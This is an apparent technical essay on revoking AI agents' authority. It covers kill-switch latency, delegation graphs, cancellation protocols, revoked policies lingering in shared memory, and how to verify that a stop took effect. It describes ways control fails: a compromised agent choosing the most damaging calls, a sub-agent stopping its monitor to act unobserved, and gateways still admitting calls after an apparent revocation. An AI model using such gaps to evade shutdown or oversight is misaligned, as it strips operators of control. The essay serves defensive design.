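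The call budget's advantage is that its limit doesn't depend on the agent's speed or on the network. An agent that works ten times faster uses up its 50 calls sooner, and it can't get more by cutting itself off from the authority. Parakhin estimates that renewing every 50 calls adds a check to 2 per cent of operations, and renewing every 10 calls adds one to 10 per cent. For hostile code, the gateway would have to count the calls, since code that controls the agent could reset a counter kept in the agent. If the gateway runs as several copies, they would have to share the count or divide the budget. Otherwise, each copy would admit a full 50 calls.

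A limit on the number of calls doesn't limit how much damage each call can do. Parakhin concedes that a compromised agent could pick the most damaging operations within its budget. For example, a single call may delete a database, which is much more harmful than fifty ticket edits.

### OpenAI's 35 seconds and 30 minutes

OpenAI introduced a large-scale example in November 2026. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the jobs using OpenAI's models for research and halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), each job sends its identifier with every request for model output. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue, and denies the request if someone has stopped the job.

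In principle, the system checks every request, so a revocation should take effect almost immediately. Raj reports that the 35-second delay comes from a caching layer OpenAI added to handle the volume of requests, and that the company is working to reduce it to zero. OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because the engine has a few uniform paths, while research code is scattered across many teams and changes often. Having few enforcement points also makes it less likely that a revocation will fail to reach one of them.

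If Control Room fails, the engine denies every request. At launch this applied only to research on frontier models, with the rest due to follow within days, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The report adds that OpenAI constantly checks for models running outside the system, which stop commands from Control Room would not reach.

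The figure is a limited measure of how fast OpenAI can stop an agent. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the research process may keep running after the model output ends, as the test worker would. CIOL also reports that OpenAI has not published independent test results, how often it has used the system, or how many of those stops were false alarms.

The 35 seconds also start only when a person or monitoring program gives the order. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes two separate 30-minute periods that may come first. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. For a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that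 the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

That rule makes pausing the default when the evidence is unclear, which seems right given how OpenAI handled the earlier warnings about Hugging Face, but it still relies on people to act. The Insider reports that the monitor watching a training run can order Control Room to stop the job. Where OpenAI allows this, the job can be stopped without waiting for a human decision.

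### An exposure budget

A builder can put these delays together in an exposure budget, an estimate of how much an agent could still do between the first sign of trouble and the moment its authority ends everywhere:

Calls admitted = call rate × (detection time + decision time + propagation time + remaining lease)

For the fleet of 200 agents making 100 calls a second, OpenAI's published limits would give the following:

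| Stage | Longest time | Calls admitted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection, until the alert goes out | 30 minutes | 180,000 |
| Decision, while people try to rule out a false alarm | 30 minutes | 180,000 |
| Propagation, including the cache | 35 seconds | 3,500 |
| Remaining lease | None beyond the cache | 0 |
| Total | 1 hour and 35 seconds | 363,500 |

This calculation is for a hypothetical fleet. OpenAI's figures are upper limits and targets, so a typical response could be much faster. The total leaves out the time before monitoring flags anything and any work already in progress that finishes after the stop. It counts calls, most of which may be harmless.

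The last two times in the formula are easy to count twice. They add together when one can follow the other, as with He and Yu's broker, which can hold an old epoch for five seconds and then obtain a credential that lasts another 900 seconds. If a lease only backs up a push, each gateway stops when the push arrives or the lease expires, whichever comes first, and the slowest gateway determines the time for the whole system. In Control Room the cache already accounts for the delay, so the remaining lease is zero.

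Eliminating the 35 seconds of propagation, like the faster kill on the build host, would remove less than one per cent of the total. Letting the monitor pause an agent without waiting for a person would remove almost half. Faster detection would help as much, but it takes more computing power, and OpenAI estimates that its monitoring already adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference it watches. Propagation becomes important once the earlier stages are automatic. If a monitor took five seconds to detect a problem and order a stop, propagation would account for 35 of the 40 seconds.

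A company can also use the budget in reverse, starting from the harm it can accept to find the longest lease it can allow. In the maintenance agent's case, the ticket-sorting sub-agent makes at most one edit every two seconds, and staff can undo a bad one. A 60-second lease at the ticket gateway allows up to 30 more edits, which seems tolerable. The code-repairing sub-agent can do more damage, so its lease at the repository gateway should be shorter. At the same pace, a 10-second lease would limit it to about five more writes. A bad deployment could take down a service, and deployments happen only a few times a day, so the cloud gateway should check with the authority before each one and fail closed.

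The authority also pushes the new epoch to all three gateways. If the ticket gateway is cut off at 3:10 and the operator also fails to pause the ticket-sorting sub-agent, that sub-agent can keep editing tickets until 3:11 at the latest. The other two gateways should refuse requests from the rest of the agent within about a second.

If the authority fails when no attack is under way, the agent's deployments stop immediately, its code changes stop within ten seconds, and its ticket work stops within a minute. He and Yu keep an emergency route for such cases, with separate credentials that only people hold and a record of every use. The company's engineers could use it to deploy until the authority is back, as long as nobody gives those credentials to the agent.

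## Withdrawing authority that agents have passed on

The operator who stops the maintenance agent also has to decide what happens to the authority it has passed on. The code-repairing sub-agent works only for the maintenance agent, so it should stop too. But suppose the ticket-sorting sub-agent also takes work from the support team's agent and has passed some of its access to a translation agent run by an outside supplier. Stopping the ticket sorter and the translation agent would interrupt the support team, while leaving them running could keep the maintenance agent's authority in use.

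A delegation graph makes the choice precise. Each agent is a node, and an edge runs from the agent that passes on authority to the one that receives it. The roots are the people or systems that hold authority in their own right, which here are the operations team and the support team.

### What to revoke

The operator wants to withdraw the authority that the maintenance agent delegated to the ticket sorter, and can direct the revocation at any of four things. One is a principal, which is a person or agent that can hold authority.

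| What the operator revokes | Who loses authority | Effect in this case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A credential | Anyone who presents it | The ticket sorter can't use that handle but can use any other it holds or obtains |
| A principal, here the ticket sorter | That agent, whoever authorised it | The ticket sorter stops for both teams, and the translation agent may continue |
| A subtree | The agent and everything below it | The ticket sorter and the translation agent stop for both teams |
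| A delegation edge | Only agents with no other path from a root | Both agents continue on the support team's authority |

Which permissions to revoke depends on the reason for revoking them. Cramer and Casini, in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, compare an employee who moves to another post with a user who has abused her rights. It makes sense to keep the permissions the employee granted to colleagues but delete those the untrustworthy user granted.

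When an agent has finished its task, the operator only needs to remove the edge, as with the employee. If the operator suspects hostile code in the maintenance agent, the ticket sorter is also suspect because it has been taking instructions from that agent, and having a second source of authority doesn't make it safer. The operator should then revoke the whole subtree and let the support team authorise the ticket sorter again once someone has checked it.

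### How far a revocation goes and how long it lasts

Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues (2001), in *Revocations*, classified revocations by three choices with two options each, which gives eight schemes. As Cramer and Casini describe them, the choices are:

- **Propagation:** a local revocation affects only the agent it names. A global one also affects everyone that agent authorised.
- **Dominance:** a weak revocation leaves authority from other sources in place. A strong one also removes it if the other grantors' own rights depend on the revoker.
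- **Resilience:** a deletion removes a grant, but someone else can issue the same grant a moment later. A negative authorisation overrides new grants until someone lifts it.

Builders can easily overlook that raising an agent's epoch works like a deletion, not a denial. Any agent that may still delegate can obtain a new handle for the revoked agent under the new epoch number, so after a suspected compromise the issuer also needs a standing denial against the revoked agent.

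Cramer and Casini found several faults in the 2001 scheme, including one that depends on timing. Suppose A has authorised both B and C, and B is about to authorise C as well, just as A makes a strong, global deletion of B's rights. C keeps its access if A acts first but loses it if B does, even though A had also authorised C directly. Two people would rarely act so close together, but agents can create delegations many times a second, so this could happen during an ordinary stop.

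### DelegateGuard's rule for descendants

In *DelegateGuard*, Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that always revokes globally. It gives each agent capabilities, which are unforgeable references to grants. A grant specifies who may use it, for what purpose, with which kinds of data and operations, where the data may go, and how many further levels of delegation it allows. An agent can create a narrower capability for another agent but can't add anything its own lacks.

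Revoking a capability revokes all its descendants. Before each action, the monitor also checks the capability's ancestors and refuses the action if any of them has been revoked. This check is useful for queued work, where a worker may wake up after someone has cancelled the task that created it. The monitor will refuse the worker's first action.

Two open models proposed the action the attacker wanted in 42 and 44 of 45 test cases with planted instructions. DelegateGuard blocked all of these actions, so the result did not depend on the models' judgement. However, Tran-Truong and colleagues assume that the attacker can't bypass the monitor or compromise the host process, so the design needs the same kind of isolation as PORTICO.

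Each capability has at most one parent, but an agent can hold several capabilities. The ticket sorter would hold one from the maintenance agent and another from the support team's agent, and revoking the first would leave the second working. However, if the ticket sorter had created the translation agent's capability from the maintenance agent's, that capability would end with its parent, and the ticket sorter would have to issue a new one from the support team's. This is inconvenient, but it stops a delegation made for one team's work from continuing unnoticed under the other team's authority.

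### Agents with several sources of authority

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, start from the agents instead of the capabilities. They assume that an agent may act as long as at least one unbroken path of delegations connects it to a root. They set five requirements for revocation in such a graph:

1. A revocation names the delegation edge that someone is withdrawing.
2. An agent that has another valid path from a root keeps its authority.
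3. An agent that has lost every path loses its authority, even if a different organisation runs it.
4. A service can check the result from signed evidence it already holds, without asking a central authority.
5. Revoking several edges together gives the exact joint result.

The first three lead to a short formula. Write reach(G) for all the agents connected to a root in graph G. Removing edge e should disable these agents:

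T(e) = reach(G) − reach(G without e)

The software lists every agent it can reach from the roots, removes the edge, and lists the reachable agents again. Agents on the first list but not the second lose their authority. Checking only whether an agent still has a parent isn't enough, because the parent may itself have lost its authority.

VERA applies this to each permission separately. If the support team authorised the ticket sorter only to read tickets, that authorisation doesn't preserve the sorter's permission to close them, which came from the maintenance agent.

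To meet the fourth requirement, the organisation that runs the parent agent signs each delegation, and the organisation that runs the child signs a complete list of the delegations the child has accepted. Without that list, someone could make an active agent look cut off by leaving out a delegation that is still in force. The check is exact only for the revocations the service has received, because VERA relies on other software to deliver them.

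Liu and colleagues compared revocation methods on 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph. In 13 of them, at least one agent had more than one parent, and in 8, organisations shared an agent. The researchers withdrew 1,960 edges one at a time. Revoking the whole subtree gave the exact result in 35.7 per cent of cases. Revoking only within the organisation that started the revocation gave the exact result in 49.0 per cent, but missed agents in all 880 cases where the loss of authority should have crossed into another organisation. In the maintenance agent's case, that method could miss the supplier's translation agent.

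VERA was exact every time, but this is weak evidence for it because its own formula defines the correct answer. The workflows were controlled examples, so the percentages don't estimate how often companies would see these errors. The workflows do show that ordinary agent software can produce the graphs in which simpler methods fail.

With 2,000 agents, the calculation took about 2 milliseconds and checking the signed proof took about 464 milliseconds. Services do this work when a revocation arrives, so it doesn't slow down each tool call.

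### Why separate revocations can miss an agent

Suppose worker C has been authorised by A and by B. The result of removing one or both edges depends on whether C needs only one of these authorisations or both:

| Edges removed | C needs A or B | C needs both A and B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A to C | C stays active | C is disabled |
| B to C | C stays active | C is disabled |
| Both | C is disabled | C is disabled |

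When either authorisation is enough, removing only A's edge or only B's edge disables no agent, but removing both disables C. Suppose two operators each withdraw one of the edges at the same time. If the software works out each result from the original graph and combines the lists of disabled agents, the combined list is empty and C stays active without authorisation.

The software should remove all the revoked edges and then calculate the result once. It can also handle the revocations one at a time if each calculation starts from the graph without the edges already removed. In random graphs, Liu and colleagues found that combining results calculated separately for each edge missed at least one agent in about 21 per cent of the sets of edges they tried. They present this as a correctness problem, not an estimate of how common the error is. The error is most likely to matter during an incident,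 when operators may withdraw several delegations together.

C might need both authorisations if deployments required approval from the operations and security teams' agents. Either team can then stop C by withdrawing its approval. If every agent further down also needs all its authorisations, removing an edge should disable everything below it, so revoking the subtree is exact and separate results can be combined safely.

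VERA doesn't cover this policy, or one that requires, for example, two approvals out of three. Its formula would leave C active after A had withdrawn, because a path through B still exists. The builder therefore has to record which rule applies to each agent. If the rule is unknown during an emergency, the operator should assume that C needs every authorisation, since the worst result is an unnecessary interruption.

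### Asking a remote agent to stop

The supplier's translation agent runs on machines that the company doesn't control, so the operator can only ask it to stop. The two main protocols for this kind of work both treat cancellation as a request.

The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) says a server should stop working on a cancelled request unless it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished it or can't cancel it. The server should not respond to a cancelled request, and the client should ignore any response that arrives anyway. The operator therefore gets no confirmation, and the client may discard the one message showing that the work went ahead. A gateway that logs late responses would preserve this evidence.

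Over HTTP, a client cancels by closing the response stream, and the server must treat a disconnection as a cancellation. Killing the harness would normally close the stream too. But if the operator pauses the virtual machine and blocks its traffic, as in the containment plan for the maintenance agent, the server may not detect a disconnection and may keep working. It is better for the gateway to hold the outside connection and close it when the operator orders a stop.

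Longer jobs may continue in the background. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* extension, a server can answer a tool call with a task handle, which the client uses to check on the job or cancel it. *Implement SEP-2663 Tasks Extension* (PranavSenthilnathan, 2026), a change to the protocol's C# library, calls this "cooperative cancellation". The gateway should keep its own copy of each handle, because the operator may be unable to cancel a task if the only copy was in the memory of a harness that has stopped running.

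The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol lets agents give one another tasks. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes an operation for cancelling a task and an error for tasks that can't be cancelled, but it doesn't require agents to reveal their plans or how their tools work. According to Google Cloud's *Method* page for the cancel operation, the caller should expect no more updates if the agent supports cancellation. A lack of updates doesn't prove that the agent has stopped working.

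The company can still refuse the translation agent's handle at its own ticket gateway. If nobody suspects an attack, the operator can send the cancellation first and leave the handle valid for a few seconds so the agent can undo half-finished work. If hostile code may be involved, the operator should revoke the handle first. Neither step retrieves ticket text the supplier has already received or stops the supplier's agent from using its own accounts.

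### Revoked instructions in shared memory

Agents can also pass on authority through notes in shared memory. Suppose an old instruction let the maintenance agent deploy with one reviewer, but a newer rule requires two. Another agent that finds the old instruction may follow it, even though no agent delegated authority to it.

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested what happens when a memory system marks such an instruction as revoked but keeps it. They stored a permissive old policy alongside the stricter policy that replaced it, then asked agents ordinary questions about what to do. None of the five memory systems enforced revocation in every case. In the two configurations that returned revoked records with their status available, the old policy always ranked above the new one, and agents chose the unsafe action in 43.1 per cent of trials. Although the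 records included their status, the agents saw only the text of the two policies, so they could not tell which was current.

A further study used decoy tools that recorded each attempt but had no real effect. In 62 of 360 runs, an agent used a dangerous tool and then saved its decision to memory. A second agent was later asked an ordinary operational question, and in 42 of those 62 runs it repeated the unsafe decision. When a filter removed revoked records from the second agent's search, the agent still repeated the decision in 13 of the 62.

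The filter couldn't remove the first agent's saved decision, because the memory system treated that decision as a new and valid record.

In a separate study, three agents shared one memory. One carried out a task, another reviewed what the policy required, and a third planned the next request. Without a filter, the first agent made the unsafe choice in 354 of 810 runs, and the reviewer independently made the same choice in 341 of those runs. When the filter covered every agent's reads, no agent made an unsafe choice in any of 810 runs.

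The results are consistent because the filter in the three-agent study also protected the first agent, which therefore never made the unsafe decision or saved it. In the tool study, the filter on the second agent came too late. Agents in that study used a dangerous tool in 8 of 360 runs even when a filter covered the first read, so the zero result is not a general guarantee. All these follow-up studies used one memory system, Graphiti, and scenarios that the researchers wrote.

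A builder should therefore filter every read and also trace saved decisions back to the instructions behind them. Each note could list the records that the agent had read before writing it. If someone revoked one of those records, the memory system would withhold the note until a person had checked it. This would probably hold back many harmless notes, and Shen and colleagues didn't test it.

Running sub-agents pose a similar problem, because they may keep a copy of the information their parent had when it started them. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, found that later corrections by the parent didn't automatically reach running sub-agents in any of the three frameworks they examined. They propose a shared log of corrections and revocations that each agent must check before it acts. Hostile code could skip that check, so the framework or a gateway has to make it.

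### Who may revoke whom

If every agent could stop every other agent, a hostile agent could use the kill switch to attack the rest. Cai and colleagues propose a default rule under which an agent may terminate only the sub-agents it created, while the main agent at the root may terminate any sub-agent.

Sub-agents with the same parent have no such authority over each other. Yet when Cai and colleagues tested OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, one sub-agent ended another's task halfway through without their parent's approval. The stopped agent was only tracking a price, but it could have been checking the other agent's work. A compromised agent could use this ability to stop its own monitor and carry on unobserved.

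A sibling may be the first to notice that something is wrong. Under the researchers' proposal, it can still request a stop, but the shared parent must approve it. That doesn't help if the parent is compromised or has already stopped, so the request should also go to a human operator or an independent monitor. In the meantime, a builder could let siblings trigger a short pause, as long as they can't pause anything that monitors them.

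The authority to revoke across teams needs a similar limit. VERA accepts a revocation only if the organisation or department responsible for the parent agent has signed it. The operations team can therefore withdraw its own delegation to the ticket sorter, but not the support team's. This protects the support team in ordinary use, but in an emergency someone must be able to override both teams.

Cramer and Casini show how such an override can do lasting damage. In their example, A authorises B and gives C the power to make strong revocations. C misuses this power to delete B's authority. When A later takes the power away from C, B's authority does not return, because the deletion left no record of what C had removed. They solve this by recording strong revocations as denials, which can become inactive when the revoker loses the right to make them.

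It seems safer to keep a kill switch's denial in place until someone reviews it, even if the security officer who ordered it loses their powers. Otherwise, an attacker who removed an officer's powers could also undo every stop that officer had ordered. The record should show who ordered each stop and under what authority, so that mistaken or malicious stops are easy to find and reverse.

For the maintenance agent, the company could give the override to its on-call security lead. At ten past three, with hostile code suspected, the lead denies the maintenance agent and both sub-agents, has the ticket gateway refuse the supplier's handle, and asks the supplier to cancel its task. The support team loses its ticket sorter for the afternoon. The sorter can return once someone has checked its saved notes and a second person has agreed to lift the denial.

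## Checking that the revocation took effect

By quarter past three, the security lead who revoked the maintenance agent's authority has reports that the revocation authority has recorded the new epoch, the message system has delivered it, and all four virtual machines are paused. But no gateway has reported refusing a request, so the lead can't yet tell whether the revocation worked.

### Six stages of a revocation

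*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides a revocation into six stages. In the paper's setting, the issuer sends each revocation to receivers, programs that each pass it on to a group of gateways.

| Stage | What has happened | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C0, issuer committed | The issuer has recorded the revocation | The message may never leave |
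| C1, queued | The sending program has stored a signed message | The message may not arrive |
| C2, transport acknowledged | The receiver has confirmed that the message arrived | The receiver may fail before storing it |
| C3, persisted | The receiver has verified and stored the message | It may not reach the gateways |
| C4, gateway enforced | Every assigned gateway has stored the refusal and issued a receipt | A faulty gateway may still let something through |
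| C5, effect prevented | No effect has committed through any of these gateways during a set period | An effect may come later or by an unlisted route |

For a delegation e and an observation window W, they define completion as follows:

Complete(e, W) = C0(e) and, for every gateway g in G(e), both C4(g, e) and C5(g, e, W)

G(e) is the set of gateways that may accept the delegation. The formula leaves out C1 to C3 because those stages only track the message's progress. The gateways, the calls to watch and the end of the window must be fixed in advance, and the result applies only to them.

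Liu and colleagues prove that evidence ending at C3 is not enough for any monitor to decide whether a revocation is complete. Two runs can have identical records up to that stage but different outcomes. In the first run, every gateway installs the refusal and denies every call. In the second, a receiver can't reach one of its gateways, which keeps its old permission and lets one change commit. A monitor that sees only the shared records must return the same result for both runs. If that result is "complete", it is wrong for the second run, and if it is anything else, the monitor fails to certify the first.

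This is the problem of the unreachable gateway from the operator's side, since the operator can't tell whether the gateway has received the revocation.

Without receipts, the operator must assume more about the gateways, for example that each one stops accepting the agent when the lease expires.

### Delivered and stored, but not enforced

Liu and colleagues reproduced this gap on 16 machines in Amazon's cloud. One machine ran Keycloak, an open-source identity server, which sent a signed revocation when a user's session ended. Two receivers, A and B, each served four gateways. A file service and a database sat behind the gateways, and the researchers counted the effects there instead of relying on the gateways' replies.

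Each block of the experiment replayed the same 225 calls under three conditions:

| Condition | Receiver B's records | Calls allowed | Effects committed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal delivery | Revocation stored, four gateway receipts | 0 | 0 |
| Receiver B cut off from its gateways | Revocation stored, no gateway receipts | 112 | 112 |
| Connection restored | Revocation stored, four gateway receipts | 0 | 0 |

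All 30 blocks gave this result, as did another 30 on a second set of 16 machines. The fault was a network rule that blocked only the path from receiver B to its gateways. In every faulted block, receiver B stored the revocation and returned a success code to Keycloak, so an operator watching either Keycloak or receiver B would have seen nothing wrong.

The share of 112 calls in 225, or 49.78 per cent, follows from the layout and is not an estimate of how often such faults occur. The researchers knew the figure in advance because they spread the calls evenly over eight gateways, which gave the four behind receiver B 28 each. They also don't treat the 60 identical blocks as 60 independent samples. The sequence of conditions is better evidence. No calls got through before or after the fault, and during it exactly the calls assigned to receiver B's gateways got through. This shows that the calls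 could have an effect and that receiver B's gateways could enforce a revocation.

The gap doesn't depend on the researchers' own gateway code either. They repeated the test on one machine with Open Policy Agent, a separately maintained policy engine. When they blocked updates to one of two engines, that engine allowed all 112 calls assigned to it.

Their tests also bear on how to repair a failed delivery, because Keycloak stops treating a pushed message as pending once the receiver acknowledges it. Receivers can also poll Keycloak for revocations, but polling won't recover an acknowledged message that got stuck between the receiver and its gateways. A revocation authority that resends until it gets an acknowledgement should wait for one from each gateway.

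An independent repair route helps but requires extra messages. Liu and colleagues simulated 1,000 gateways and suppressed the normal delivery path to a fifth of them. Gateways admitted an average of 0.9 calls each after the revocation with push plus a separate repair route, and 50.5 when they polled a log. With half the gateways suppressed, the repair route held admitted calls to 1.7 per gateway but needed 9.5 messages per gateway. The researchers had set a limit of 8.1 messages beforehand and reported the result as a failure.

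### A live agent under the same fault

The replayed calls were fixed, but a real agent reacts to a refusal. Liu and colleagues therefore ran an existing test agent, unmodified and using gpt-4.1-mini, on ten file and database tasks. They ran each task twice without a revocation, twice with a normal one and twice with the fault. In the runs with a revocation, they ended the agent's Keycloak session after its first tool call and waited until both receivers had the message before letting the agent continue.

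| | Normal delivery | Delivery with the fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs in which the agent made further calls | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Further calls | 31, all denied | 344, all allowed |
| Effects committed | 0 | 145, across 16 runs |

The gap between 31 and 344 calls probably arises because an agent soon gives up when every request fails. The agent's behaviour determined the number of calls in each condition, so the test doesn't give a rate builders could apply elsewhere. It does show that an agent that can still act may carry on long after the revocation looks complete.

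The test used one model, ten tasks and one machine. Only 4 of the 60 runs completed their task correctly, so the evidence is mostly about a failing agent, which may retry more often than a successful one. In five of the 40 runs with a revocation, the agent stopped before making another call. Those runs had no effects after the revocation, but they don't show that a gateway would have refused another call. Similarly, an operator who sees no activity after a stop needs to send a test request to find out whether the gateway would refuse it.

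The researchers also wrote a monitor that applies the completion formula and returns one of four results: complete within the declared limits, partly enforced, indeterminate, or violated. A violation is permanent, so a late receipt can't erase an effect that has already committed.

They compared the monitor with two simpler rules on eight prepared cases, only one of which was complete. The rule that treated C3 as completion wrongly passed the other seven. The rule that treated C4 as completion wrongly passed five, including three in which the monitor found a violation despite having every receipt. The monitor made no errors, but the correct answers came from the same definition of completion that it implements. It also relies on the operator for the evidence of C0 to C2.

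### Root-scoped quiescence

The completion formula follows one delegation through a list of gateways, so it can miss work that the delegation started elsewhere, such as a timer set to fire after the observation window closes. Zhu and Wang instead start from a root, such as the operations team, and try to show that none of its revoked authority can produce further effects. They call this state root-scoped quiescence.

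Their counterexample of the queued message and the reservation, which a remote worker could still use after an apparently successful shutdown, shows how the protocol works. If the agent's authority carried epoch 7, the steps would be:

1. The root's ledger makes a cut, a single durable record that ends epoch 7. Nobody can issue or pass on authority under that number any more. The same record fixes the list of systems to check and the list of messages sent between them under epoch 7. The cut alone doesn't stop the remote worker, which already has its authority.
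2. Every system where an effect can commit installs a fence against epoch 7. If the worker tries to use the reservation after the provider's fence is in place, the provider refuses.
3. If the provider accepted the worker's request before installing the fence, it issues a receipt that identifies the effect and shows that the acceptance came first.
4. Each message on the fixed list must end in exactly one way. A listed system accepted it, a fence refused it, or it expired. If the worker accepted the queued message, the resulting task also has to be accounted for.
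5. Each system signs a report on its own part, and a verifier combines the reports. It issues a certificate only if they are complete and consistent.

The worker also serves a second root, and can continue for that root only after an explicit switch to its authority.

This doesn't require the systems' clocks to agree. A request may reach the provider after the cut but before the provider's fence. The provider only has to check its own log to see whether it accepted the request before or after that fence.

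Step 4 is necessary because every system can accurately report that it has no work left while a message is travelling between them. For example, the repository might report an empty outgoing queue just before it sends a deployment request, and the cloud account might report an empty incoming queue just before that request arrives. A deployment may then follow even though both reports were correct.

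In the 1980s, computer scientists studied a similar problem called distributed termination detection, which means determining when a computation spread over many machines has finished. It has finished when every process is idle and no message is in transit. Dijkstra and Scholten published a method in 1980 for computations that spread out from one process, and Mattern described methods that count messages in 1987. Zhu and Wang also account for messages in transit, but they track each message individually, because the totals would still match if one message disappeared and another arrived twice.

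Quiescence differs from termination. The ticket-sorting sub-agent can keep working on the support team's authority after the operations team's authority is quiescent, so the computation hasn't terminated. A computation can also look finished because every process is idle, while a job scheduled for two in the morning means the authority isn't quiescent. A termination detector only observes, whereas Zhu and Wang's protocol uses fences to prevent further effects.

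### Three verdicts and the limits of an opaque service

The verifier gives one of three verdicts:

- **Quiescent:** every listed system has reported, every fence is in place, and all the old work and messages are accounted for.
- **Not quiescent:** the evidence shows something specific that is still open, such as a live task or an unanswered message.
- **Indeterminate:** no such problem is known, but some evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory.

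A known problem takes priority over missing evidence. If one system reports a live task and another doesn't respond, the verdict is "not quiescent". A timeout never counts as success, because waiting longer can't turn either negative verdict into "quiescent".

A verifier can never confirm that an opaque service is quiescent, because the service offers no complete list of pending work, no fence and no other reliable way to learn whether old work has ended. Suppose the outside supplier's translation service is opaque. It may have nothing left to do, or it may hold a delayed task that can still use the company's authority. If the company can't tell these cases apart, a verifier that returns "quiescent" will be wrong in the second, so "indeterminate" is the only safe answer. Asking the supplier again won't help unless it provides new evidence.

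The company may still be able to make the narrower claim that no further ticket edits will get through, even if the supplier's agent is still running. It can establish this by placing a fence at its ticket gateway, provided the supplier can edit tickets only through that gateway.

### What 17 cases and 44 altered traces show

Zhu and Wang tested an implementation on 17 prepared cases, and all 17 gave the expected result. The most informative cases started from the same situation, with a worker that had already scheduled an effect:

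| Action taken | Cases | Late effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted in both, after the worker had acknowledged the cancellation |
| Cut without a fence | 1 | Accepted |
| Cut and fence | 2 | Refused in both |

The comparison shows that the fence caused the refusal, because the effect was scheduled before the actions differed. The fence also worked in two further cases, after a restart and against a process with out-of-date information. Two cases with missing evidence correctly gave "indeterminate".

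Zhu and Wang also wrote a separate program to check the recorded traces. They altered valid traces in 44 ways, for example by moving a message's sending time to after the cut, then recalculated the digests so that they wouldn't expose the tampering. The checker rejected all 44, so it must have examined the meaning of the records as well as their integrity.

The 17 cases demonstrate that the implementation behaves as intended in situations its authors anticipated, but they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. All ran locally with simulated effects and no outside services, so they don't show that a real cloud provider or agent protocol can supply the required receipts. The same authors wrote both the implementation and the checker, so they could have overlooked the same problem in both.

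The general claim rests on a mathematical proof, which assumes that the list of systems covers every route to an effect, that every fence works, and that nobody has compromised the programs that report. Hostile code that controlled a gateway could produce a false report, so the certificate depends on isolation as much as the revocation does.

### What the two methods certify

| | Liu and colleagues' completion result | Zhu and Wang's certificate |
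| --- | --- | --- |
| What someone revoked | One delegation | All authority from one root under one epoch |
| What it covers | Listed gateways and calls | Every listed system and message channel the authority could reach |
| How long it applies | Until the observation window closes | Indefinitely, if the assumptions hold |
| Requests accepted before the refusal took effect | An effect during the window is a violation | Allowed if a receipt accounts for each one |
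| Main basis | Gateway receipts and observed effects | Signed reports and a proof |

Effects can still occur after a "quiescent" verdict, because Zhu and Wang treat an effect as committed from the last point at which a system could have refused it. If the cloud account irrevocably accepted a deployment at 3:09, the deployment could finish after the verifier issues the certificate. The certificate doesn't undo earlier effects or show that every process has stopped.

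Each method covers a weakness in the other. Test requests can reveal a gateway that reports a fence but doesn't enforce it, a failure that would break an assumption of the proof. A full account of outstanding work can reveal a scheduled job that a five-minute observation window would miss.

### The IETF draft on control delivery

*Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation* (Abak, 2026) turns similar distinctions into requirements for records. It distinguishes five steps: deciding to stop an agent, sending the order, receiving it, applying it and observing its effect. Evidence of one step doesn't count as evidence of the next.

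Abak counts obligations, each of which pairs one order with one target. An order to five gateways creates five obligations, and a receipt from one gateway can't satisfy another's. The checker must finalize the list of targets before reading any replies, or a gateway that never answers could drop out of the count. Each obligation then gets exactly one delivery result, such as "confirmed", "explicit failure" or "unconfirmed", and the counts for each result must add up to the number of obligations.

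An order with no targets must also appear in the report. If the security lead mistypes the agent's name, the order might match no gateway, and a report that counted only failed deliveries would show no problems.

The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. IETF's *I-D Action* (2026) announced the current 46-page version, written by a single author, on 4 September. The draft expires on 8 March 2027 unless someone updates or replaces it. Its intended status is "Informational", so publication wouldn't make it a standard. Abak lists no independent implementation.

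The IETF's work on agent protocols is also at an early stage. At a July 2026 session, participants supported forming a working group by 154 votes to 51 but rejected the proposed initial scope by 124 to 38, according to IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*. A builder can use Abak's draft as a checklist now, but products may not support it and its details may change.

### A checking procedure for the maintenance agent

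The following procedure combines the draft's accounting with the two research methods. The first two steps have to happen before an incident.

1. **List the targets.** Suppose the ticket gateway runs as two copies. The targets are then the repository gateway, the fence on the repository's merge queue, both copies of the ticket gateway, the cloud gateway and the supplier's service. Keep a second list of whatever can hold work or authority, including queues, scheduled jobs and task handles from outside services.
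2. **Prepare test requests.** The gateways accept each of the agent's handles from only one virtual machine, so a copy used elsewhere would fail for the wrong reason. The authority can issue a test handle under the agent's epoch, tied to the checking machine and valid only for a harmless action such as editing a dummy ticket. Use it regularly while the agent is in good standing, because a later refusal means little if the request never worked. Testing the merge fence requires a dummy merge that is already in the queue.
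3. **Number the order and record the time.** Every receipt should identify the order, its exact content and the gateway that applied it.
4. **Collect a receipt from each target.** A message service's success reply doesn't count. Record whether each target received the order and whether it applied it as separate facts.
5. **Send the test requests.** Send one directly to each copy of a gateway, because a load balancer might send them all to the same copy. Then look in the repository, ticket system and cloud account for any effect.
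6. **Account for earlier work.** Match every request accepted before the refusal took effect to its outcome, and match each message sent between services to its acceptance, refusal or expiry.
7. **Watch for longer than the longest known delay.** If a merge can wait two minutes, a one-minute window is too short. Delete the two o'clock job instead of watching until morning.
8. **Give a verdict and its scope.** Name the targets, the times and any missing evidence. If a receipt arrives later, issue a new report and keep the old one.

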